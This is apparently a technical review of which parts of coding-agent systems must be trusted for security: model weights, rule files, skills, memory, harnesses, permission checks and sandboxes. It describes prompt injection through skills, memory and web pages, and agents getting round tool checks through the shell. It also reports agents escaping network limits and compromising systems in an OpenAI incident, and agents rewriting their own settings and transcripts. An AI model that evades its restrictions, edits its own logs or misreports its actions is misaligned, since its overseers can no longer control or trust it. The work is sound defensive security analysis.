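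Most of these threat models begin with an attacker who plants text for the agent to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets broader requirements, which apply whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, an error or a model's own misaligned goals. It cites an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, in which some of the models' usual safeguards were switched off. Agents got around their network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. The wrongly trusted part was a shared package service with wider network access than the agents were supposed to have. Because the membership test does not depend on why an agent misbehaves, it covers this case, which a threat model limited to prompt injection would not.

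### Two senses of "trusted"

The survey's treatment of the model makes more sense if we separate two meanings of "trusted". The word can mean that nobody has replaced the model's weights or planted a hidden behaviour in them since the developer released them, or that the model's output is right on every possible input. The first is a claim about a file and the people who handled it, so it does not imply the second. For example, a model with unaltered weights can still follow an instruction hidden in a web page.

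*SoK* defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. It includes the weights because one of the attackers it considers poisons a model before deployment. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator", but this refers to the model's output, which the system has to validate before running. The two statements are compatible, but they don't show that the weights belong in the TCB under every security policy.

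Under the first policy in the example, tampering with the weights would make no difference, because the membership test already assumes the worst possible model and the container limits that model's commands like any others. The weights have to be inside the trusted computing base only if the policy depends on the model's behaviour. The survey includes such a goal in its list of things to protect, namely the agent's adherence to its intended policies and goals. Intact weights are necessary but not sufficient for that goal.

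PerMIT separates the two meanings by describing its models as "isolated from the attacker, not assumed benign". Its security proofs hold even if the models behave adversarially. If a model picks the wrong one of several values that the user typed or endorsed, PerMIT counts this as a failure of usefulness, outside its threat model. Under the third policy, the same mistake would be a breach.

### From "central part" to "untrusted component"

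The apparent reversal between the two papers by the overlapping group most likely comes from two uses of the term TCB. *Systems Security Foundations* defines the TCB as a component or assumption that an attacker cannot influence. Taken literally, this excludes any model that reads outside text, because prompt injection can influence it. Yet the paper counts models as part of the TCB, including the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The definition seems to describe what a system should rely on, while the examples describe what existing agents do rely on. The paper treats this mismatch as a basic problem and suggests that provable defences built on such unpredictable models may be impossible.

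*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead defines the TCB as the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It requires designers to build agents so that the model is not one of those parts. It assumes nothing about the model's goals or its resistance to manipulation, and it allows that someone may have planted a back door in the weights. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB, so the interfaces the model can reach must withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

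The papers differ mainly in purpose, since the earlier one describes agents as they are and the later one prescribes how to build them. New attacks don't explain the change, because both papers analyse the same eleven, and the earlier paper had already noted a growing body of work that treats the model as untrusted. Both positions can be correct. A model is inside the TCB if its learned refusal is the agent's only protection against leaking a key. Using a sandbox to keep the key out of reach puts the same model outside the TCB for that policy.

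The later paper also defines its policies more precisely, as rules that apply at the "action boundary", the interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. A forbidden action that the monitor blocks there does not count as a security violation, even though the model requested it. But adding a harmful line of code to a file that the agent is allowed to edit can pass the monitor as a permitted action.

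One earlier concern remains in the later paper: if a language model writes the policy or acts as the monitor, the TCB again contains a part whose behaviour nobody can specify exactly. The policy is also on the list of trusted components, and an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer must set it. Outside content must not be able to widen the agent's permissions on its own.

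## Must rule files, skills and retrieved documents be trusted?

A text file has no effect on an agent until some program reads it. Its place in the TCB depends on which program that is and what the program does with the text. Files in a software project can play three roles:

- A file is advice if the harness merely passes it to the model. A line in CLAUDE.md that asks the agent to run the tests before each commit is advice.
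- A file is configuration if the harness obeys it. Settings files contain permission rules, name the tool servers to start and define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call.
- A file is a statement of the policy if it defines what the checks should allow, for example a list of forbidden actions that a program converts into checks.

One file can have several roles. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, usually begins with a few fields, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The prose is advice, but *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) points out that Claude Code's harness acts on one of the fields, `allowed-tools`, by pre-approving the listed tools until the user's next message. Rules that deny a tool or require a prompt still apply.

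Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. The harness enforces the permission rules. It checks the rules that deny an action first, then those that ask the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first match. Anthropic says that text in CLAUDE.md can change what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

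Whether a file is in the TCB depends on whether it serves as advice, configuration or a policy statement. Suppose a container keeps the deployment key out of the agent's reach. Advice is outside the TCB because the membership test already assumes that the model will behave as badly as it can, so hostile advice adds no risk. Configuration and the policy statement are inside because a hostile line of configuration can give the agent access it didn't have, and a line missing from the policy statement can remove a check.

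Now suppose the developer copies the key into the container and writes in CLAUDE.md that the agent must never send it anywhere. The key's safety then depends on that sentence, on the model following it, and on the absence of any other text that might cause the model to do otherwise. All the advice the model reads is now inside the TCB, and so is the configuration that determines what text and tools the model receives. The policy statement is also inside, although it is now just another text the model is supposed to follow.

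Configuration needs protection from the agent as well as from outsiders. Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp wrongly trusted a settings file that the agent itself could rewrite, including the list of commands that ran without approval. *Systems Security Foundations* recommends making such files immutable for the agent and requiring a person to approve any change. Since version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, a project's own settings can no longer turn on the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

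### How far agents follow rule files

Rule files consist largely of rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, estimates that 98.2 percent of the sets of agent instructions contain at least one rule. On average, 52.6 percent of a project's statements are rules, and the rest are descriptions or references. However, a model assigned these categories, and human coders agreed with it only 82 to 83 percent of the time on rules versus descriptions.

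In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow rule files by comparing 621 versions of the files with 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories. They had a model write a small script to check each instruction whose effect should be visible in the code, and kept a script only if it passed its test cases and agreed with at least one independently written script. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. The study covers ordinary project conventions, so it can't show how agents treat a security rule under attack.

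Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a rule file keeps coding agents from crossing security boundaries. He ran agents with and without a 278-word file, switched off their permission prompts, and placed a gate that contained no model between them and a mock service. In 90 steps behind the gate, the agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. These numbers are too small to show whether the file made a difference. An error in the run script also left Dhuri with no ungated runs to compare at the three boundaries that involved the service.

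The file did influence the agents' code. It contained a rule to add idempotency keys (identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice) and another to do exactly what the task specified. On these tasks the two conflicted. Three agents followed the task, while OpenAI's Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Even honest advice can therefore breach a policy that merged code does only what the developer asked for. Advice is inside the TCB for that policy unless something checks the code.

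### Can a prompt hold a reference monitor?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied Anderson's three requirements to common defences for agents, as part of a wider comparison between agents and operating systems. Some of their verdicts are:

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Spotlighting (marks around outside text) | No | No | No |
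| Training a model to rank instructions, or to separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues conclude that a reference monitor can't be implemented in the prompt, however carefully someone words the rules or trains the model. They give three reasons. The model may not follow a rule in its prompt, so an action can bypass the rule. Injected text can override the rule, because both reach the model in the same input. Nobody can verify the rule's effect, because it depends on a neural network whose behaviour can't be fully inspected. The paper bases these conclusions on analysis and reports no attack success rates.

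The argument about bypassing is convincing. A harness may even remove a standing rule from the model's context when it condenses a long conversation. Training the ranking into the model avoids that problem, which may be why this approach gets partial credit, although the paper's text says that all defences in the prompt fail all three requirements.

The verdict on tampering is easier to dispute. Anderson required that the controlled programs be unable to alter the check, and injected text can't alter the weights that store a trained ranking. But the model processes the injected text and the rule in the same computation, so the wording of a hostile request can change how the model applies the rule to it. One could call that a wrong decision instead of tampering, but an attacker gains the same thing either way.

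Prompts fail most clearly on verification, but the audit's test is lenient on the alternatives. It covers whether someone can check the policy in advance, whereas Anderson's panel wanted the whole mechanism to be small enough to analyze completely. Many host sandboxes rely on a general-purpose kernel with millions of lines of code, so they would fail the original requirement too. They still have an advantage over a prompt, because persuasive text doesn't change the rules a kernel enforces.

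There is some evidence that prompt rules lower the rate of failure. In all five runs of Dhuri's experiment without the rule file, one agent sent the service an access token it had found in the repository. In five runs with the file, the token never reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Rules take little effort to write, so they are worth using to reduce accidents.

A lower failure rate helps much less against an attacker. *Systems Security Foundations* gives the example of a monitor that correctly denies access 99 percent of the time, leaving one percent for attackers to exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can also improve their odds by searching for wording that works. Prompt rules therefore resemble what Microsoft calls defense-in-depth. They make a breach less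 likely, but the model remains in the TCB if nothing else protects the key.

### Turning rules into checks

A rule file only advises the agent, but a developer can have its text converted into checks that run outside the model. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to rewrite each rule as an unambiguous statement and sort it into one of four kinds. Specialised generators then produce the checks in Python. While the agent works, the tool intercepts its shell commands and file changes, runs the checks and returns an error if an action fails a check.

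The rule file now contains the policy, so it belongs to the TCB, along with the translation and the code that runs the checks. A mistranslated rule may permit what the developer meant to forbid. But the translation happens before the agent starts work, and a person can read the resulting Python, so the translation is easier to review than a model's obedience during a task. The tool can also update its checks when the rule file changes, so an agent with permission to edit the file could weaken its own checks unless someone reviews the edit.

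Many rules can't be translated into programmatic checks. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from a user's corrections and sorts them into four groups. Simple rules without exceptions can become programmatic checks. Rules that need interpretation go to a checker based on a language model. Clear rules that can't be checked reliably remain guidance, and ambiguous rules stay inactive, so the agent never sees them. Before activating a check, the system generates examples that comply with the rule, violate it or fall outside it, and has a separate model call label them without seeing the expected answers. It activates the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every example. A few examples can catch a crude mistranslation, but they can't prove that the check matches what the user intended.

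### Documents that have to steer the agent

*Systems Security Foundations* explains why developers cannot simply forbid the model to follow any text but their own. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's description, so that description has to affect its behaviour. The paper also gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue in a project's issue tracker. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed the task, and the user is probably glad. Whether such a change is helpful or harmful depends on where the text came from and how much it changed the task.

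Software has faced a similar difficulty with dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches and runs more code while it is already running. Kernels do this with drivers, editors with plugins and browsers with the scripts on web pages. The usual solution is to put a boundary between the TCB and the loaded code, and to limit the code's access with permissions or a sandbox. Browsers have several such mechanisms:

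- Content Security Policy determines which outside scripts a page may load.
- The same-origin policy limits the page data that a script from elsewhere can read.
- A sandboxed frame isolates outside content from the rest of the page.
- Subresource Integrity checks that a script hasn't changed since the page's developer approved it.

*Systems Security Foundations* finds that agents lack two safeguards that browsers have. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, while an agent can't easily establish the source of an instruction. A browser's sandbox also works the same way every time, whereas the nearest equivalent inside a model is a learned ranking of instructions. In addition, a web page's owner decides which scripts to include, but an agent's user often gives it an incomplete request and expects it to find further instructions as it works.

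Some of the browser's protections would transfer more easily than others. A harness could record where a file came from, or compare a skill with the version somebody approved. The sandboxed frame is harder to copy. A container limits what the agent can do in response to any of its input, but it can't give a downloaded document fewer rights than the developer's request, because the same model acts on both with the same tools.

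When the container enforces a policy, retrieved documents and tool descriptions are therefore outside the TCB for that policy. If the key is protected only by the model following its instructions, the TCB includes every page the agent might open. It then has no fixed size, much like Xen's TCB before Murray and colleagues split it.

### Surveys of skills and settings

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an installed skill as a runtime dependency because it can supply code and settings as well as instructions. Agents seldom treat skills with suspicion. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents in 5,629 runs with deliberately harmful skills. One went along with the harmful step in about 96 percent of cases and the other in 72 to 74 percent. They explicitly recognised a safety problem in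 only 1.99 percent of all runs.

It is less certain how many published skills are dangerous. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after filtering. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters picked out 12,847 candidates, and a language model then judged each one. It flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1 percent of those analysed, and 5.2 percent had patterns that Liu and colleagues rated high severity. Skills with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of containing a flagged pattern.

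Two researchers also labelled 200 skills by hand. Against their labels, the method had a precision of 86.7 percent (the share of flagged skills that really had a problem) and a recall of 82.5 percent (the share of problem skills that it flagged), with eight false alarms and eleven misses. Allowing for such errors and for variation between runs, Liu and colleagues put the true rate at 23 to 30 percent. But their definition of a vulnerability is broad and includes malicious code, careless code and merely risky habits, such as failing to specify the version of a dependency.

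Skill scanners often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 percent of cases, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. The scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that the marketplace's automated review classified as malicious, the malware service VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent, and a scanner that examines instructions and permissions flagged 6.8 percent. The study has no human labels to show which of them was right.

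Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Matters* that many of the warnings marketplaces attach to skills are false alarms. They collected 238,180 skills and noted that marketplaces flag between 6 and 46.8 percent of the skills they list. They then had a model judge whether each of 2,887 flagged skills matched the repository it came from. Only 15 of them, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers inspected 18 of the repositories and judged all of them benign.

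The 0.52 percent figure from Holzbauer and colleagues is probably too low for skills as a whole. Their sample left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository to examine and where an earlier audit had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. They also acknowledge that an attacker could build a harmless-looking project around a malicious skill. Their figure isn't directly comparable with the 26.1 percent from Liu and colleagues, because a skill can be risky without showing any sign of bad intent. A team that installs whatever a scanner passes has added the scanner to its TCB, and scanners disagree so much that the team has little reason to call any one of them trustworthy.

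The best evidence on configuration comes from Kapner and colleagues, who examined 3,171 public repositories, of which 2,660 were assembled agent setups and 511 were collections of skills. They found a security exposure in 409 of the setups, or 15.4 percent. In 260 setups, or 24.5 percent of those with any tool-server configuration, the settings listed a tool-server package without specifying its version, so they didn't determine which code would run. In 67, the settings granted broad rights to execute commands, such as permission to run any Python program, and 101 contained skills with broad advance approval to use tools. Some setups had more than one of these exposures.

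A second program rechecked the findings, and one of the researchers reviewed them by hand. His verdicts matched the recorded labels in 93.3 percent of cases, but in only 70.7 percent of the cases that had needed a model's judgment. Both programs had wrongly treated a broad permission for the search command "find" as permission to run anything, although Claude Code excludes the dangerous forms from automatic approval. Correcting this removed 62 findings. Kapner and colleagues did not measure how many exposures their scanner missed, or whether the settings had caused any harm. Their sample also overrepresents projects that advertise their agent setups, so the percentages may not hold for private companies.

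These exposures are in files that the harness applies, so a broad permission in one of them increases what a misled model can do, even if the model follows none of the advice in the repository.

### Notes that an agent writes for itself

The harness does not enforce the notes that a model saves for later sessions, as in Claude Code, so they are only advice. But the model may have read other people's text before writing them, so a prompt injection that would otherwise end with the session can persist in a note.

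In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues ran scripted sessions of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input in the next session. A note in the user's own memory file appeared in every project. Deleting the file did not remove every copy, because the session record already contained the text.

Memory can connect two sessions that a developer meant to keep apart. Suppose the agent reads web pages on Monday without access to the deployment key, then uses the key to deploy the product on Tuesday. If the model reads Monday's notes on Tuesday, and nothing protects the key except the model's obedience to its instructions, the web pages are in Tuesday's TCB even if Monday's container worked perfectly.

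The ChatGPT application for macOS wrongly trusted its stored "Memories", even though text from an outside document or website could enter them. According to *Systems Security Foundations*, the fix was to check the web addresses that ChatGPT will contact. This makes leaks harder but doesn't control what enters memory. The paper recommends cleaning text before storing it, or at least asking the user.

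*PerMIT* puts a confirmation gate between the agent and its memory. The agent has two models. The protected model plans the work and chooses the tools, while a second model without tools searches the untrusted memory. When the protected model recalls something from outside, it receives only an opaque handle, which it can pass on but not read. To use the content itself, it must go through the gate, where a person or another model sees the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, then accepts or rejects the value.

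PerMIT has two security theorems, and a proof checker has verified their core for a single user. Action Integrity covers the tools that PerMIT classes as sensitive. Every argument that reaches one is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity covers the model's behaviour. It compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting conditions, typed input, randomness and schedule, but may have completely different untrusted content in memory. With DT for everything the gate displays and decides, and Beh for everything the protected model does, the theorem states:

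If DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂), then Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Hidden content can thus influence the protected model only through what the gate displays. This removes most of the stored text from the TCB but adds the gate, whoever makes decisions there, and the code that labels sources and displays values. The proofs assume that the labels and displays are correct and that stored content can't change.

The designers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an instruction in one session and triggers it in a later one. With ordinary retrieval from memory and no defence, up to 80 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With PerMIT and a gate that accepted everything, 0 to 10 percent did. With language models deciding at the gate, no attack succeeded, but the agents did less useful work. In the worst case, a small model at the gate cut one agent's utility score from 90 to 50. Nobody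 has yet tested these gates against an attacker who keeps adapting the planted text to them.

PerMIT treats outside files and codebases as untrusted, which would include a rule file in a repository the developer has just downloaded. Approving such a file's text at the gate shows that somebody authorised it, not that it is correct. An approval also has no limit on task, purpose or time, so the agent can later use the same value with the same tool for a different job without asking again.

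## How much of the harness and its tools must be trusted?

A settings file takes effect only if the harness applies it, so the harness may belong in the TCB. By Heiser's rule of thumb, the million-line harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues describe would contain 1,000 to 3,000 bugs, some of which are likely to affect security. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. An entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, so getting the model to produce a forbidden answer was not enough.

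How much of this code must be trusted for a policy to hold depends on where the sandbox is. An inner sandbox encloses only the commands that the agent runs, while an outer sandbox encloses the whole harness. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is an inner one. According to Anthropic, it restricts shell commands, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host.

If the policy is that no file outside the workspace changes, a harness with an inner sandbox is in the TCB, because a bug in its file tool could overwrite any of the user's files. An outer sandbox takes the harness out of the TCB for this policy, because even a hostile harness could write only where the sandbox allows. Even with an outer sandbox, other policies depend on particular functions of the harness.

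### The agent as an operating system

*Ring-0 by Default*, by Li and colleagues, compares agents with operating systems to work out which protections a harness lacks. (Ring 0 is the processor mode in which a kernel has full control of the machine.) The paper counts an agent as an operating system if the agent shares the machine's resources among several activities, lets programs use them only through a fixed interface, and keeps state that affects later sessions. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI meet all three criteria, as do the agent platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT.

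Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks. They then looked for the agent's counterpart to each one in documentation, source code and research papers, and gave it one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another path avoids | A path check in the file tool | 26 |
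| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | Resuming a session, which restores text and not the running state | 14 |
| Novel | Operating systems have no equivalent | Tokens, a computing resource that is also money | 9 |

The nine novel mechanisms also carry another verdict, so the first four rows add up to 116.

Agents reproduce the functions of an operating system far more completely than its protections. Eleven mechanisms have the same structure in agents as in operating systems. Seven of them are functions, and the other four are protections (hooks, separate address spaces, virtualisation and sandboxing) that all work at the border between the agent and its host. Inside the agent, all six mechanisms for limiting and accounting for resources are missing, as are nine of the twelve for files.

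The map shows how little there is to enforce a policy within the agent, such as a rule that one sub-agent may not read another's notes. The figure of 65 is not a count of security holes, since the list includes items such as a debugger, which none of the three policies in the earlier example depends on. Li and colleagues point out that a sandbox on the host does not change any verdict about the agent's interior. The map would therefore look the same for an agent in a perfect container, where the policy about files outside the workspace would hold despite every gap.

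Li and colleagues base most of the verdicts, 84 in all, on their own analysis of documentation and design, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart. They also tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on the three command-line agents, mostly where they could not tell from the documents whether code or prompt text enforced a boundary.

Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model's choices. This is close to the membership test. In other runs, a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the actions, usually with five repetitions. Li and colleagues judged the results from the state of the container because a tool's own report could be wrong, as when one tool printed "deleted" after the harness had refused the command.

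Sixteen of the 25 tested mechanisms matched the analysis, seven turned out to work in a more specific way, and two changed from missing to degraded. Those two, process identifiers and message sender labels, exist in some form in all three agents but are not dependable. If the 84 analytic verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. But the tested mechanisms were not chosen at random, so the rate may not apply to the others.

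The experiments used one model and ran the agents without their interactive interface. Each result applies to one version of a product. Even when all five runs gave the same result, the true rate could be as low as 57 percent. The scripted runs are stronger evidence about the harness because they don't depend on how a model behaves.

### Building the input

The code that assembles the model's input is in the TCB for any policy that depends on the model's behaviour. For example, the policy that merged code does only what the developer asked for depends on the model if nothing checks the agent's code before the team merges it. An outer sandbox doesn't help, because the harness can drop half of the developer's request without leaving the sandbox.

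Secrecy depends on the same code, because that code determines what leaves the machine. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sends prompts and the files the model reads to the provider with or without a sandbox. An outer sandbox removes this dependence only for secrets that it keeps out of the harness's reach. This is hard to do for the access key, because the harness uses it to call the model. In their experiments, Li and colleagues kept this key in a relay outside the container, which put the relay, rather than the harness, in the TCB for the key.

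The harness must also be trusted to load projects safely. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, which had a trust check but acted on a project before the user had confirmed trust in it. One flaw could let the project's code run, and the other could leak data, including access keys. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

The date also reaches the model as text. Li and colleagues gave agents a certificate to renew and a change freeze to respect, and put a false date in a note. The agents did not act on the false date in any of the 30 runs, because they checked the system clock. But when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. If a policy forbids deployment before a certain date and only the model checks the date, the tool that supplies the time is inside the TCB. Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time and that something outside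 the model apply the rule.

### Permissions and tool calls

A permission check decides whether a tool call runs, while a sandbox limits what the call can reach once it is running. OpenAI describes the same two layers for Codex. An outer sandbox takes the permission code out of the TCB for the policy about files outside the workspace. It can't replace that code for a rule that the agent must ask before every push to a shared repository, because a container that allows connections to the repository's server has no way to ask anyone. (If a second model gives the answer, as in the Auto-review mode that OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes, that model joins the TCB.)

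Permission rules often match the text of a command, which makes them fragile. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed to block what they were meant to, depending on the kind of bypass.

*Ring-0 by Default* found more generally that a model can get around one tool's check by using another tool. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace even in bypass mode, which switches off permission prompts, but its shell tool had no such check. When Li and colleagues asked a real model to write a file outside the workspace, with no attacker involved, it did so through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

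In bypass mode, the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI did not check paths. In the other two modes tested, Claude Code relied on an approval prompt and Codex CLI on a kernel-enforced sandbox. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which server they were contacting, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent reached it in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent did not reach it because the model never tried, not because the harness blocked it.

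A check inside one tool does not protect a resource that another tool can reach. In Anderson's terms, the check isn't always invoked. Every tool with access to the same file or server must then be trusted too, and a shell can start any program on the machine. A check that the operating system applies to the process covers every tool the process runs, so the TCB needs to include only the operating system and the check's settings. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) also argue for placing checks where the system resolves a path, starts a process or opens a connection.

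The operating system can't take over every check, though, because of what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls a semantic gap. A kernel can refuse a write to a directory, but it has no representation of "sensitive data" or a task's purpose, and agents turn requests expressed in those terms directly into shell commands.

According to Anthropic's documentation of the Bash sandbox, a sandbox entry that denies reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. Claude Code does use its permission rules against reading a file when it configures the sandbox, so a restriction written as a permission rule covers both the Read tool and sandboxed Bash commands.

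With an inner sandbox, the harness also decides when to use it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a required component is missing, the harness runs commands without the sandbox unless it is configured to exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to retry it outside. In manual mode the user normally approves the retry, and in bypass mode it normally runs without a prompt. Administrators can disable these retries, and developers can exempt whole commands from the sandbox. The kernel enforces the sandbox boundary, but the code and settings that determine which commands run inside it remain in the TCB. With an outer sandbox, this decision no longer matters for the host, because the harness itself starts inside the sandbox.

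Those settings need protection too. OpenAI says that one local file can set Codex's sandbox mode, approval policy, reviewer and writable directories. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all three agents could rewrite their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that approves file edits. The experiment did not test whether the agents then adopted the new settings.

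A developer might also rely on the harness to stop a running task. Codex CLI stopped a task precisely, but Claude Code reported success while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. If the policy is that a stopped task has no further effects, an outer sandbox removes the need to trust the harness, because a person can shut down the whole container.

### Sub-agents

A harness can start sub-agents, which are additional model sessions that each work on part of a task. A developer might want a sub-agent to have less access than its parent, such as permission to read web pages but not to change files. In all 45 runs of Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could. However, Claude Code's documentation describes separate permissions for sub-agents, so a developer may be able to restrict them by configuration.

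A single sandbox around a parent agent and its children can't enforce different restrictions on each of them. Each agent needs its own sandbox, and they must not share anything they can write to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that in the OpenAI incident described earlier, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a package service that all of them could write to.

The parent model also needs a reliable way to distinguish one sub-agent's text from another's. Each harness labels a sub-agent's report with its sender, but the parent receives the label as text, so a report can contain a false one. Claude Code rewrote a false label inside a report, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a format that kept the real label distinct. In Codex CLI, a false label looked the same as a real one. If a policy gives some sub-agents more authority than others, the labelling code is in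 the TCB, even when the harness runs inside an outer sandbox.

Several agents may also edit the same file. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool detected that the file had changed since the agent last read it. Yet in 99 valid runs with a real model, the agent never overwrote the other edit, mostly because it read the file again first. So in most of these cases, a policy against losing anyone's work depends on the model rereading the file before it writes.

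### Session records and logs

When a developer resumes a session, the harness rebuilds the model's input from a file on disk. Li and colleagues added a forged record to this file, and all three agents wrongly trusted it. In all 24 runs, the harness presented the record to the model as a message from the user. Resuming the session did not restore the earlier permission mode. In Claude Code, it did restore a scheduled task, although the task did not start during the test.

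Anyone who can write to the session file can therefore speak with the user's authority in a later session. This affects every policy that relies on the model following the user, including the one about merged code. An outer sandbox limits what the resumed agent can reach, but it doesn't establish who wrote the record. Li and colleagues recommend checking the record before the harness loads it and renewing consent to any restored schedule. They have reported the behaviour to the vendors.

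An agent's transcript often serves as the log of what it did. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. An operating system's kernel prevents this by writing its audit trail where the audited program can't alter it. If the security policy requires accountability, the TCB includes the harness and everything else that can write to the transcript. Putting the agent and its log in the same sandbox doesn't stop the agent from altering the log.

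Among the problems they list, Li and colleagues give top priority to an independent log and a way to undo a task that stops halfway. They want an append-only record of every tool call, kept outside the agent. They also want each action linked to the input that caused it. This is harder because a log kept at the edge of a container records which server the agent contacted but not which document caused it to do so.

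A container can make up for several of the missing resource limits by capping memory, disk space and the number of processes. It can't cap spending on tokens, so a spending policy depends on the harness or the model's provider. Li and colleagues found no token budget in the agents they studied, but Barbaste and colleagues found a cost limit in the tiny Mini-SWE-Agent.

### Eleven attacks

The experiments show which checks are absent or partial. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers cases where the misplaced trust led to a demonstrated attack, analysing eleven attacks on real products against five principles. Three of these, least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance, appeared earlier. The fourth, secure information flow, means keeping sensitive data out of places the policy forbids. The fifth, the "human weak link", requires designers to allow for people's mistakes.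 All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles each attack violated.

| Case | What was wrongly trusted | Also violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Content of incoming messages, and links in the answers | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A tool that could make any local port public | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Tools with access to both secrets and the open network | Least privilege |
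| Claude Code | A list of commands that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Text of an issue ticket, with approvals switched off | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agent | Instructions on a web page | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | Web pages read while logged in elsewhere | Human weak link |
| ChatGPT for macOS | Stored memories | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | A settings file that the agent could edit | Tamper resistance |
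| DeepSeek | Model output that a browser treated as code | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | Model output sent straight to the terminal | Complete mediation |

Least privilege failed in six cases, complete mediation in three, and each of the other two principles in two. The paper's prose differs slightly from its summary table. It adds least privilege to the macOS case, adds complete mediation and tamper resistance to the Cursor case, and omits human error from the Operator case.

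These eleven cases are better evidence of where trust was misplaced than of how common each failure is among agents in general. Ten come from the blog of one security researcher, J. Rehberger, and most demonstrate data theft, which by its nature violates secure information flow. In several cases, the misplaced trust was in an ordinary part of the harness or a tool, such as a list of approved commands, a settings file or the code that displays an answer. A more obedient model would have made these attacks harder, but the paper's proposed remedies are mostly changes to these components, such as preventing the agent from editing settings, fixing the range of ports, or cleaning the output before a terminal shows it.

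An outer sandbox with an open network connection would not have prevented the theft of secrets stored inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* similarly argues that a sandbox for Claude Code has to restrict both files and the network. A compromised agent can send out the files it reads if the network is unrestricted, and it can tamper with its surroundings to gain network access if only the network is restricted.

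### What each kind of sandbox adds to the TCB

A sandbox removes code from the TCB only by adding some of its own. For protecting the rest of the developer's machine, the options in Anthropic's comparison depend on the following parts:

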